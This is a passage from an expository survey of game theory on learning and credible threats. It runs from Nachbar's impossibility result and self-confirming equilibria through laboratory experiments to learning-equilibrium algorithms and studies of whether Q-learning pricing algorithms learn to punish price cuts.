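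If both start with heads, Ann then plays heads forever and Bob plays tails forever, so Ann loses every round from the second on. Once she has seen Bob play both heads and tails, the only strategy she had considered that still fits is flipping a coin, and against a coin she may as well keep playing heads. Her belief fails because she had not considered Bob's best reply. Adding more strategies to her list does not help, because the best reply to the longer list is even more complicated.

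Nachbar's theorem applies to any "neutral" list of strategies. Roughly, a list is neutral if it does not depend on the payoffs, treats players and actions alike, and includes trivial variations of every strategy on it. In games where neither player has a weakly dominant action (one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does), sufficiently impatient players cannot all learn to predict the listed strategies and also find a best reply on the list. In some games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, this holds however patient the players are. The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is dominant, or the entry game, where accommodating is weakly dominant for the incumbent.

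According to Nachbar, learning can succeed in these games, but caution alone does not guarantee it. Players' expectations must be partly coordinated before the game begins.

Simpler learning rules avoid the problem, but they give players beliefs that are plainly false. In fictitious play, a model from 1951, each player assumes that the opponent draws an action with the same unknown probabilities in every round, whatever has happened before. Such a player cannot be deterred, because they believe that nothing they do affects the opponent's future actions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Ann would defect in every round, however patient she was.

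### Superstitions that last

Players who have learned all they can from experience may be in a self-confirming equilibrium. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) define this as each player best responding to beliefs that are correct on the equilibrium path. In a Nash equilibrium, players must also be right about what would happen if they deviated alone.

Suppose the entrant stays out because it expects a fight, while the incumbent plans to accommodate. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, since the entrant would gain by entering. If the entrant knew the incumbent's payoffs, it could deduce that the incumbent would accommodate, but it would not have learned this from experience.

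The entrant can keep its false belief only as long as it never experiments. In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2006), Fudenberg and Levine study how much rational, patient players would experiment. In their model, people from large populations play a game many times, each time against a new, randomly chosen opponent. Inexperienced players replace older ones who leave. Players see only how their own games end, and they start with beliefs that rule nothing out. Fudenberg and Levine look for outcomes that persist as lifetimes grow without limit and players then become ever more patient.

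One example comes from the Code of Hammurabi. Under its second law, a person accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took the accused's house. If the accused survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law could deter false accusations only if people believed that the river was more likely to drown the guilty.

In the model, a suspect decides whether to commit a crime. If there is a crime, a witness accuses either the criminal or an innocent person. Suppose half of the people who enter the river drown, guilty or not, and death has a payoff of −10. The criminal gains 3 from the crime, and the witness gains 2 from a false accusation. The table shows the witness's expected payoffs.

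| Witness accuses | True expected payoff | Expected payoff if the river never drowned the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal | −5 | −5 |
| An innocent person | −3 | −8 |

Lying is actually better for the witness, but a witness who believes in the river's judgment tells the truth. Committing a crime then has an expected payoff of 3 − 5 = −2, so nobody commits crimes.

Young suspects try a few crimes, then give up crime after discovering that witnesses accuse them and that about half of the accused drown. (Fudenberg and Levine treat each player as a family or gang that survives the death of a member.) Witnesses would have to lie to discover that guilt does not affect who drowns, and they seldom get the chance because there are few crimes.

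Suppose a witness thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the river ignores guilt, and that a single lie would settle the question. Her first lie has an expected payoff of −7.5, compared with −5 for telling the truth, so she loses 2.5 by lying. If the river does ignore guilt, she gains 2 on every later occasion. With a crime in every round and δ = 0.95, the expected future gain is 0.1 × 2 × 19 = 3.8, which exceeds the loss, so she lies to find out. If a crime occurs in only one round in a hundred, the expected future gain is 0.038, and she always tells the truth.

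Fudenberg and Levine compare this law with a simpler superstition, that lightning strikes criminals dead. The superstition would prevent crime equally well if people believed it, and it needs no witnesses. But anyone can test it by committing a crime. Most patient young people would do so, find that lightning does not punish crime, and keep committing crimes.

The difference lies in how far the false belief is from the path of play. A position is one step off path if a single deviation leads to it. The lightning belief concerns what happens after a crime, which is one step off path, while the river belief concerns what happens after a crime and then a false accusation, which is two steps off path. Fudenberg and Levine call an equilibrium subgame-confirmed if it is a Nash equilibrium and play in every subgame that starts one step off path is self-confirming. Subgame perfection is stricter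 because it requires a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, however many deviations it takes to get there.

Fudenberg and Levine prove that subgame-confirmed equilibria can persist among patient learners in simple games, which are finite games where players see all earlier moves and nobody moves more than once in any play of the game. They also assume that no player is indifferent between their own actions and that players do not randomise, although Nature may do so off the equilibrium path.

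A wrong belief about a threat that is never carried out can persist even in a game without chance. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol move in turn, and each can stop the game or pass. Whoever stops gets 1 and the others get 0, but if all three pass, everyone gets 2. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, everyone passes. But if Bob wrongly expects Carol to stop, he plans to stop. Ann correctly expects this, so she stops first. Carol would have passed, but Bob can learn this only if someone in Ann's position passes, which is rare, and he then passes too.

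The entry game has only two moves, so entry and the fight it provokes are both within one deviation of the path of play. In simple games of this length, if no player is indifferent between their own actions, patient learning leads exactly to the subgame perfect outcomes. Young entrants try entering, the incumbent accommodates them because it knows its own payoffs, and entrants learn that it won't carry out its threat to fight.

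### Punishing those who do not punish

In a repeated game, a punishment that holds players to an agreement starts one step off the equilibrium path. Ann can defect and see whether Bob punishes her. A threat to punish Bob if he does not punish Ann is two steps off the path, since it takes effect only after both have deviated. If players rarely deviate, Bob rarely gets to see what happens when he doesn't punish Ann, so a false belief that she or others would punish him for letting her off could last a long time.

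This is only an analogy. *Superstition and Rational Learning* covers finite games in which each player moves at most once and then meets a new opponent. In a repeated game, the same players move in every round, and an experiment can change how an opponent behaves from then on.

That makes some threats even harder to test. Suppose Ann and Bob are cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, and Ann thinks that Bob uses grim trigger with probability 1 − r and always cooperates with probability r. If she defects from now on, she averages 2 in the second case and only 2(1 − δ) in the first. She gets 1 by cooperating, so the test pays if

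2r + 2(1 − δ)(1 − r) > 1.

At δ = 0.9, a player is willing to test the threat only if r is above 0.44. This threshold rises to 1/2 as δ approaches 1, so more patient players are less willing to test it. A player who tests grim trigger and finds that the threat is real loses cooperation forever, whereas an entrant that is fought loses only one round.

### Threats that players must test

Spiegler (2005), in *Testing threats in repeated games*, makes tests part of the definition of equilibrium. Players must have seen a threat work to believe it, whereas under subgame perfection they believe it because they can reason that the opponent would carry it out. Spiegler imagines players who have to justify their actions to an outsider. For example, a national leader who wants to convince voters that a costly conflict is necessary first tries a soft policy, so that everyone can see the rival exploit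 it.

In the long run, a player may forgo an immediate gain only if they took that gain the first time they faced the same situation and so tested the threat. Spiegler defines a "situation" as a state of the opponent's strategy, which has a finite number of states. The example uses the game of chicken, in which each player gets 4 if both play C and 0 if both play D. If only one plays D, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1.

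| Round | Ann | Bob | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | Bob tests Ann's threat |
| 2 | D | C | Ann punishes Bob, and this also tests his threat |
| 3 | C | D | Bob punishes Ann |
| 4 onwards | C | C | Both cooperate |

After three rounds, each player has seen the other punish, and if the players are patient, cooperating from round 4 on is a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. Their play in the opening rounds is not optimal, because both take a short-term gain even though they expect the punishment to outweigh it. So not all of Spiegler's equilibria are Nash equilibria.

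Grim trigger cannot support cooperation under this definition, because the test would set off the permanent punishment. Strategies that punish for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the same situation also fail, because the players have to test each other at almost the same time, and at least one would then have to accept a short-term loss that no tested threat justifies. More elaborate strategies can support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but patient players need at least five rounds to establish it.

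Spiegler's definition also removes agreements that subgame perfection allows. If a stage game has only one pure-strategy equilibrium, and it is better for both players than any other outcome, the definition only allows them to repeat it. The game with C and D from the discussion of permanent punishment is an example, since both players get 1 by playing C. A schedule in which both play D in two rounds out of five can be subgame perfect, because the threat of an extra round of D is credible. But a player either tests this threat and finds that it leads back to C and the best payoff in the game, or never tests it, and in neither case has a reason to accept D.

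A player who punishes only for fear of being punished for not doing so must test that threat too, if the situation arises. Spiegler's definition therefore covers threats that learners in the river example would not test. But it assumes that players run these tests, whereas Fudenberg and Levine derive the amount of experimentation from the players' own interests. Spiegler suggests that testing each threat once could be a rule of thumb for players unsure of their opponent's strategy.

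### Learning from mistakes

Players who sometimes make mistakes gather evidence about threats without meaning to. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (Foster and Young, 2003) studies players who hold one hypothesis at a time about how their opponents play. They occasionally compare it with recent play and adopt another if it does not fit. They need no prior knowledge of their opponents' strategies or payoffs.

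In *Learning to Forgive* (Norman, 2006), strategies and hypotheses depend only on the last m rounds. Players nearly always choose an approximately best reply to their hypothesis, but they play every action with at least some small probability. When they reject a hypothesis, any other has some chance of replacing it. Because every action is always possible, every history of m rounds keeps recurring, including those that begin with a deviation. Some may be very rare. If each mistake has a probability of 1 per cent, a history that requires three particular mistakes in a row occurs about once in a million rounds.

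Foster and Young prove that, for any ε > 0, the players' strategies form an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game at least 1 − ε of the time. For long stretches, the strategies are also close to subgame perfect. This is the strongest link between learning and credible threats in this literature, and it avoids Nachbar's objection because the players optimise only approximately and drop a hypothesis that fails instead of updating a fixed prior. However, play never settles permanently, because sooner or later a player rejects even a correct hypothesis by chance and the search starts again.

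Norman asks which equilibria such players would visit most. Norman shows that two patient players spend almost all of their time near efficient equilibria in which cooperation recovers from mistakes, provided they usually replace a rejected hypothesis with one close to it.

Grim trigger is credible, but it does not last in this process. After one accidental defection, both players defect forever and each gets the worst payoff the equilibrium allows. If Ann comes to think there is a small chance that Bob will cooperate again at some date, she has little to lose by trying it herself, because he is already punishing her as hard as he can. If Bob comes to think the same, they start cooperating again. Players find it harder to leave forgiving strategies, because a mistake does not trap them in a bad outcome from which any change looks attractive. In Norman's example, each player cooperates if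 both did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise, so one mistake leads to a single round of mutual defection.

### What people learn in the laboratory

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had students play many repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each against a randomly assigned opponent. After every round, the game continued with a fixed probability of 1/2 or 3/4, which serves as the discount factor δ. Each player got 25 points if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. Mutual cooperation gave each player 32, 40 or 48 points, so the three payoffs and two probabilities made six versions of the experiment.

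The table gives two thresholds for δ under these payoffs. Grim trigger is a subgame perfect equilibrium when δ is above the first. When δ is above the second, a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to use grim trigger or to always defect does better with grim trigger. The second threshold is higher because this player is unsure of the opponent's strategy.

| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Grim trigger is an equilibrium if | Grim trigger is better at even odds if |
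|---|---|---|
| 32 | δ ≥ 0.72 | δ ≥ 0.82 |
| 40 | δ ≥ 0.40 | δ ≥ 0.61 |
| 48 | δ ≥ 0.08 | δ ≥ 0.39 |

With a payoff of 32 and δ = 1/2, no equilibrium supports cooperation, and cooperation declined as the students gained experience. It also stayed low in versions that met only the first condition, such as a payoff of 40 with δ = 1/2. Cooperation became common when both the payoff and the chance of continuing were high. Meeting the second condition did not guarantee it, since many experienced students still defected with a payoff of 48 and δ = 1/2. People therefore often failed to learn to cooperate even when a credible equilibrium supported cooperation.

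Drew Fudenberg and Gustav Karreskog Rehbinder tried to predict such results in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (2024). In their model, experience affects only whether a player cooperates in the first round of each new game. After that, behavior depends only on what happened in the previous round. On data it had not been fitted to, the model predicted cooperation at least as well as models with more parameters and machine-learning methods that are harder to interpret. Much of what people learn in these experiments thus seems to be whether cooperating in the first round is to their advantage.

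Cooperation rates are not evidence of whether the students' threats were credible. Subgame perfection excludes no Nash equilibrium payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, so both concepts allow the same amount of cooperation. The strategies are more informative. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Dal Bó and Fréchette asked participants to design strategies that would play in their place. The strategies they chose included grim trigger and tit-for-tat.

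Grim trigger is subgame perfect if δ is high enough, but tit-for-tat almost never is. Suppose Ann and Bob both use tit-for-tat, and Ann has just defected once. If Bob retaliates, they take turns defecting, and his payoffs are 50, 12, 50, 12 and so on, which average 33.7 with δ = 3/4. If he forgives her, they return to cooperation, which gives him 48 in the version with the highest payoff. Ann faced the same choice when she defected, so if she was better off cooperating, Bob is better off not punishing her. Unless alternating and cooperating give exactly the same average payoff, tit-for-tat either fails to deter the defection or relies on a threat that Bob would rather not carry out.

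But people who choose tit-for-tat in the laboratory may have good reasons to retaliate. They don't know their opponent's strategy, and retaliation is the best reply to someone who will keep defecting. Because many opponents defect, players also see many real punishments, so these experiments don't reproduce the situation in which a threat works and is never tested. An experiment that separates Nash from subgame perfect play would need a game in which the two allow different outcomes, such as "Destroy the World" with a δ between 1/6 and 4/5, where only an empty threat can keep Ann to the agreement.

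## Learning algorithms that punish deviation

The last section took the players' way of learning as given. But a firm that hands its pricing to software has to choose a learning algorithm to play all the rounds for it, and a rival may choose one that exploits that algorithm.

### Learning equilibrium

In *Efficient Learning Equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) proposed treating the learning algorithm itself as the player's strategy. They supplied the proofs in a longer article of the same name (2004). In their model, two players have k actions each and do not know the payoffs of the stage game. After every round, both see the two actions and the two payoffs. A learning algorithm maps everything a player has seen so far to probabilities for the next action. Players care about their long-run average payoff, without discounting.

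Two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if, whatever the payoff table is, neither player gains by switching algorithms while the other keeps theirs. "Always play the first action" cannot be part of one, because in some tables the second action gives a higher payoff even against an opponent who does everything to punish it. A learning equilibrium is an ex post equilibrium in which the unknown state is the payoff table, so it does not need the commonly known prior over payoff tables that Harsanyi's approach starts from.

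A learning equilibrium could take arbitrarily long to reach good payoffs or to make deviation unprofitable. An efficient learning equilibrium adds two requirements. If both players follow their algorithms, each must soon average at least what some equilibrium of the stage game would give them, less a small tolerance. If one player deviates, the deviation must soon stop being profitable, again up to a small tolerance and except with a small probability. "Soon" means within a number of rounds that grows no faster than a fixed power of k and of the required precision.

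Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that such an equilibrium exists by constructing one:

1. Explore. One player repeats each action k times while the other cycles through all k actions. After k² rounds, they have tried every pair of actions and both know the whole table. With two actions each, this takes four rounds.
2. Settle. Both compute an equilibrium of the stage game, use a shared rule to pick one if there are several, and play it forever.
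3. Punish. If one player departs from the exploration schedule, the other stops pursuing their own payoff and from then on tries only to minimise the deviator's.

The punishment is the difficult part, because the punisher may not yet know what hurts the deviator. Suppose Bob stops following the schedule, and his payoffs, which can lie between 0 and 10, are these:

| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|
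| Ann plays A | 6 | 2 |
| Ann plays B | 3 | 5 |

If Ann knew this table, she would play A one third of the time and hold Bob to an average of 4. Because she doesn't, she assumes that he gets 0 in every cell she has not seen, and plays whatever would hurt him most if that were true. Suppose she has seen only that he gets 6 when she plays A and he plays C. She then plays B. If Bob replies with C, he gets 3, and B still looks like her best choice, so he can keep getting 3 a round, which is less than 4. If he then switches to D, he gets 5, but she fills in that cell too. She now plays A with probability 1/4 and expects to hold him to 3.75. He can average 4.25 by playing D, but only until she happens to play A against it, which shows her the last cell of the table.

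Her assumption never overstates Bob's payoffs, so the payoff she expects to hold him to is never above his true minmax payoff. He can exceed that expected payoff only in rounds that may reveal a new cell, and there are at most k² cells. His long-run average is therefore close to his minmax payoff or below it. Cooperating would have given him a stage-game equilibrium payoff, which is at least his minmax payoff.

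### Able to punish, but not willing

This construction is a Nash equilibrium for every payoff table, but it is not subgame perfect. As in the Nash folk theorem, a punisher faces no penalty for stopping. Ann's algorithm replaces her payoffs with the opposite of Bob's, so it does not account for the punishment's effect on her. In "Destroy the World", if Ann breaks off the exploration, Bob's algorithm ends up playing R forever, which is the same empty threat as before.

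Brafman and Tennenholtz use "credible threats" to mean threats that players are able to carry out. A player who does not know an opponent's payoffs may not know how to punish that opponent, and Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm solves this problem. Selten instead asked whether players would want to carry out their threats.

Credibility matters more in their second construction, which aims for the largest total payoff instead of a stage-game equilibrium. The players learn the payoff table, play the pair of actions with the highest sum, and one pays the other enough that both get at least their minmax payoffs. Because these actions may not be a stage-game equilibrium, the threat has to hold the players to the agreement in every later round as well as during exploration.

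### When players cannot see each other's payoffs

The exploration works because each player sees the other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz use two games to show that an efficient learning equilibrium may not exist if players see only their own payoffs and each other's actions.

| Ann's and Bob's actions | Ann | Bob in game 1 | Bob in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, L | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| T, R | 0 | 100 | 1 |
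| B, L | 5 | −100 | 11 |
| B, R | 1 | 500 | 10 |

In game 1, Bob does better with R whatever Ann does, so the only stage-game equilibrium is B and R, which gives Ann 1 and Bob 500. In game 2, he does better with L, and the only equilibrium is T and L, which gives Ann 6 and Bob 9. An efficient learning equilibrium has to give both players close to these amounts. They must therefore play B and R nearly always in game 1, since Bob gets at most 100 from any other pair of actions, and T and L nearly always in game 2, since Ann gets at most 5 from any other pair.

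If the game is game 2, Bob can behave as his algorithm would in game 1. Ann cannot tell the difference because her own payoffs are the same in both games, so they end up at B and R, where Bob gets 10 instead of 9 and Ann gets 1 instead of 6. She cannot deter this by threatening to punish him, because an honest Bob in game 1 would act the same way and be punished too. This is the same incentive compatibility problem that arose with private types.

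The problem disappears if both players always receive the same payoff. They can play at random for long enough to try every combination of actions, then each repeat the action they played when the highest payoff first occurred. Neither player has a reason to deviate, so no threat is necessary.

### Two later designs

Researchers in machine learning took up the idea for richer games, in which each round consists of many moves, such as two players crossing a grid to reach a reward. Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, consider symmetric games, where no player has a built-in advantage. Their algorithm learns three things about each opponent: what the opponent gets if everyone cooperates (V_c), the most they can get by defecting (V_d), and the most they can get while everyone else is trying to lower their payoff (V_r). After a defection, the others retaliate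 for

K = (V_d − V_c)/(V_c − V_r)

rounds, rounded up. This is the gain from one defection divided by the loss from one round of punishment.

In a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 0 while the victim gets −3, the formula gives K = 1. A player who defects once and then suffers one round of retaliation averages (0 − 2)/2 = −1, the same as by cooperating. With two rounds of retaliation, the average falls to −4/3. Jacq and colleagues found that adding one more round of retaliation made the algorithm much more robust against selfish learners.

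The formula leaves out the punisher's payoff, so it can prescribe a punishment that a punisher gains by skipping. In one of the designers' test games, three players divide a cake, and each can share, rob or poison. If all share, each gets 1/3, and a lone robber gets 1/2. If two players poison the cake, the third gets 0 by sharing and −1/2 by robbing. The formula prescribes one round of poison after a robbery, in which both poisoners get 0. But if the robber shares in that round, either poisoner could get 1/4 by sharing too. The algorithm would not punish that poisoner, because it retaliates against players who do not cooperate, and sharing is cooperating. The designers describe their method as a rule for a team, and team members who follow the rule do not need credible threats against each other.

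In the experiments, several learners each played against the new algorithm. Two were selfish. One was a policy-gradient learner, which adjusts its choices directly towards higher payoffs, and the other used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation and usually picks the best. Neither ever ended up with a higher score than the algorithm got against itself, and in the cake game the Q-learners learned to share. All of this assumes that players see each other's rewards and can coordinate when to explore, so that nobody mistakes exploration for defection.

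In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) dropped the second assumption. In their setting, people or firms each submit a learning algorithm to act for them. These players first need to agree on a welfare function, a measure of how good an outcome is for all of them, such as the sum of payoffs. Clifton and Riché's algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, learns a policy that maximises this measure and a punishment policy trained only to minimise the other player's reward.

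Because the algorithm cannot see the opponent's policy, it fits two models to the opponent's actions. One assumes that the opponent is learning to cooperate by the agreed method, and the other allows any behaviour. If the flexible model fits clearly better, the algorithm punishes the opponent for one episode of 20 rounds and announces the punishment so that the opponent does not treat it as a new defection.

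Two copies of the algorithm learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game of collecting coins on a grid. An opponent that imitated the test, and defected only when it expected to escape detection, also ended up cooperating. Against a purely selfish learner, the algorithm punished effectively but received low payoffs itself. Clifton and Riché regard such low payoffs as normal for punishments that enforce an equilibrium.

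These experiments do not show whether an owner would let a learning algorithm carry out a costly punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting hurts the other player and is also the best reply to a defector. In the coin game, a player gains 1 from any coin and the other loses 2 if it was theirs, so taking the opponent's coins both punishes the opponent and brings an immediate gain. A game like "Destroy the World" would have separated the punishment from the gain.

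An opponent can also exploit the algorithm's test for defection. Clifton and Riché let one owner choose how readily the algorithm detects defection, while the other chose between learning tit-for-tat and an exploiter. Over 4,000 rounds, the equilibrium gave the first owner an average payoff of −1.23 and the second −1.08, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Some exploitation is therefore worthwhile over a short period, although play eventually converged to cooperation.

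Later work on which algorithms people would choose mostly limited the options available to them. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, lets each player add a bias to an otherwise standard Q-learner, for example in favour of cooperating, and looks for biases that are best replies to each other. An unbiased learner could easily exploit a player with a very strong bias, but moderate biases can help both players return to cooperation after it breaks down, and the equilibrium biases often do. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), firms choose how often their algorithms experiment, and that choice alone can lead to high prices. Neither paper addresses whether anyone would carry out a threat. For detection, Clifton and Riché had used a plausible but unproven test, and a proper statistical treatment appeared in 2026.

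### Test-then-punish

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who have agreed to randomise. Suppose Bob has promised to toss a fair coin in every round and play whatever it shows, but Ann sees only his action. If he plays heads nine times in a row, it might be chance or cheating, so Ann can't be sure there is a deviation for grim trigger to punish.

In their scheme, everyone plays the agreed probabilities and tests whether the other players' past actions fit them. When a test rejects, all players switch permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game. This is Friedman's punishment, so nobody wants to abandon it once it starts. It is doubtful whether players want to follow the scheme before then.

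The anytime test lets players check after every round. Ann keeps a running score that starts at 1. In each round, she takes the probability that she would have forecast for Bob's action from his record so far, divides it by the agreed probability, and multiplies the score by the result. Her forecast for heads after t rounds is the number of heads plus 1, divided by t + 2. If Bob only ever plays heads, the score after n rounds is

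2ⁿ/(n + 1).

With two players and a 5 per cent limit on false punishment, she punishes when the score reaches 2/0.05 = 40. The score is 28 after eight heads and 51 after nine, so she catches him in the ninth round. If he is honest, the probability that his score ever reaches 40 is at most 1/40, by an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. The chance that either player is ever punished undeservedly is therefore at most 5 per cent.

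The drawback is that the score depends on every past round. Suppose Bob tosses the coin honestly for 1,000 rounds and gets 500 heads and 500 tails, which puts his score at about 0.04. If he then plays only heads, the score takes about 125 rounds to reach 40, instead of the nine it would take from the start of the game. The longer his honest record, the longer he can cheat, so no fixed discount factor δ deters him after every history, and the anytime test does not give a subgame perfect equilibrium.

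Capitaine and colleagues prove only that the algorithm gives an approximate Nash equilibrium against stationary deviations, in which a player uses the same wrong probabilities in every round from the start. They don't cover a player who cheats after a long honest spell, and they explain that a test cannot in general detect every pattern of cheating. If cheating is stationary, patient enough players can get close to any payoffs that give everyone at least as much as the stage-game equilibrium used as the punishment. The longer detection takes, the more patient players must be, because a cheat keeps the gains until then.

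In the batch test, players divide the game into blocks of L rounds. At the end of each block, they compare the frequency of each action in that block with the agreed probability. If any player's frequencies are too far off, the players start punishing in the next block. Each block is tested separately, so an honest record in earlier blocks doesn't help Bob pass a later one. To pass, he has to get the frequencies nearly right, so he can only shift them slightly in his favor and take his most profitable actions first. The gain is small if δ is high, so the batch test works against all deviations, not only stationary ones.

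### What the relaxed definition allows

Capitaine and colleagues call the result subgame perfect in a relaxed sense, with two tolerances, ε and η. In each round, there must be a set of histories that the equilibrium strategies produce with probability at least 1 − η. After every history in that set, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. After the remaining histories, the players' strategies need not be close to optimal.

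Some relaxation is unavoidable. Suppose a block has 100 rounds and the test allows between 35 and 65 heads. If Bob's coin shows 70 heads in the first 70 rounds, he will fail whatever he does, so he has no reason to keep tossing it. Such a history is extremely rare when he is honest, and the definition reasonably excludes it.

But the definition leaves out other histories too. Capitaine and colleagues write that it reduces to the ordinary definition when the tolerances are zero. This is true only if the equilibrium strategies give every history a positive probability. If the players do not randomise, every history that contains a deviation has probability zero, so the definition does not apply to it. In "Destroy the World", the agreement that rests on Bob's empty threat satisfies the definition with both tolerances at zero for any δ of at least 1/6.

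Test-then-punish is therefore credible because its punishment is a stage-game equilibrium, not because of the definition. Capitaine and colleagues note that the harsher minmax punishments would require incentives for the punishers, and they leave those out.

The batch test also loses the guarantee against false punishment. Each block carries a small risk of a false alarm, so over infinitely many blocks an undeserved and permanent punishment is certain to come eventually if the players really randomise and the test is not too lax. It usually comes so late that it does little harm to average payoffs, but Capitaine and colleagues concede that players who care about fairness or dislike risk may prefer the anytime test.

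The guarantees are also far from practical. For two players with two actions each, and ε equal to one tenth of the payoff range, the formula for the block length gives about 1.1 million rounds. The discount factor δ must then differ from 1 by no more than about six billionths.

### Do pricing algorithms learn to punish?

A designer wrote all of these punishments into the algorithms. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing software could learn to punish on its own. In their simulations, two firms set prices at the same time in each round, each using a Q-learner that could condition its price only on the two prices from the previous round. After hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error, prices settled well above the stage-game equilibrium and somewhat below the monopoly price.

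The researchers then forced one firm to cut its price for a single round. The other firm cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both prices went back up. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to deter price cuts by punishing them. This matters to economists because, under an influential definition by Joseph Harrington, high prices are collusion only if firms reward each other for keeping to them and punish departures, as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) explains.

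Learning algorithms that adapt to each other may not reach an equilibrium, so Calvano and colleagues checked for one after training. About half of their pairs of algorithms were in a Nash equilibrium on path, but their strategies were rarely subgame perfect.

In theory, Q-learners can sustain credible threats. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove a folk theorem for them. For any feasible payoffs above the pure-strategy minmax level, players who are patient enough have a subgame perfect equilibrium that comes close to those payoffs and requires them to remember only a limited number of rounds. The equilibrium is strict, meaning that any deviation makes the deviator worse off. Q-learners whose estimates start close enough to those of the equilibrium will, with high probability, keep playing it. The theorem does not show that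 learners who start elsewhere will learn credible punishments.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners keep prices high in two ways. In one, their estimates contain a credible grim trigger, which the learners never carry out. In the other, which the paper calls naive collusion, they never punish. An observer who sees only the prices cannot tell the two apart.

Two papers from autumn 2026 disagree about what the algorithms have learned. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats them as implicitly following one of Abreu's simple penal codes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested that kind of interpretation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the environment of Calvano and colleagues, switched off learning, and examined what each algorithm would do after any pair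 of prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first reproduced the original finding. After a forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the one-round cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of them. But testing a single kind of deviation proves little, because the one-shot deviation principle requires checking every action after every history. With 15 possible prices there are only 225 histories, so they could calculate the best reply to each opponent with its strategy held fixed. Switching to that reply raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average, and in all but one of the pairs at least one firm could gain.

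On this evidence, these algorithms fail an easier test than Selten's subgame perfection. A threat that does not make deviation unprofitable does not support even a Nash equilibrium, so there is little need to ask whether it is credible. This result is worse for the algorithms than the original figures, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the new pairs trained for a fixed two million rounds rather than until their behaviour stabilised.

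Other checks also suggest that the algorithms had not learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one firm to raise its price, which should not provoke punishment, the rival still cut its own price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, prices would return to the same point or the same short cycle from any starting position, so a return to high prices after a price cut is not evidence that the algorithms were responding to the cut. Pairing algorithms from separate training runs reduced the markup over the competitive price by 80 per cent. A firm whose algorithm had its own rule for punishing rivals would have kept more of that markup. The algorithms could have stored such a rule, because punishment strategies that the researchers wrote by hand fit into the same table of estimates.

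In this account, high prices survive because the algorithms stop experimenting and so never discover that deviating is profitable. Similarly, an entrant that stays out never learns that the incumbent would accommodate it, except that the threat the algorithms fail to test would not deter them if they tested it.

Other studies also find high prices without deterrence. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes learners that are slow to learn the value of the competitive action, so their estimates move together and overstate the value of cooperation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that one widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, obtained more than 80 per cent of the possible extra profit within about 5,000 rounds by always charging a high price, which a rival could easily undercut. The same paper finds that several other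 learners, including Q-learning, do punish deviations. However, it tests whether a one-round deviation pays, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that their pairs could pass that test and still be open to exploitation.

All these results come from simulations, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in real pricing software. The disagreement still affects what a regulator should do. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes to detect and dismantle the punishments instead of targeting high prices, which would not help where prices are high without threats. Separating algorithms that trained together might help, but perhaps not for long. When Calvano and colleagues gave their algorithms new partners and let them keep learning, the extra profit fell from 85 per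 cent of the maximum to about 20 per cent, and then partly recovered.
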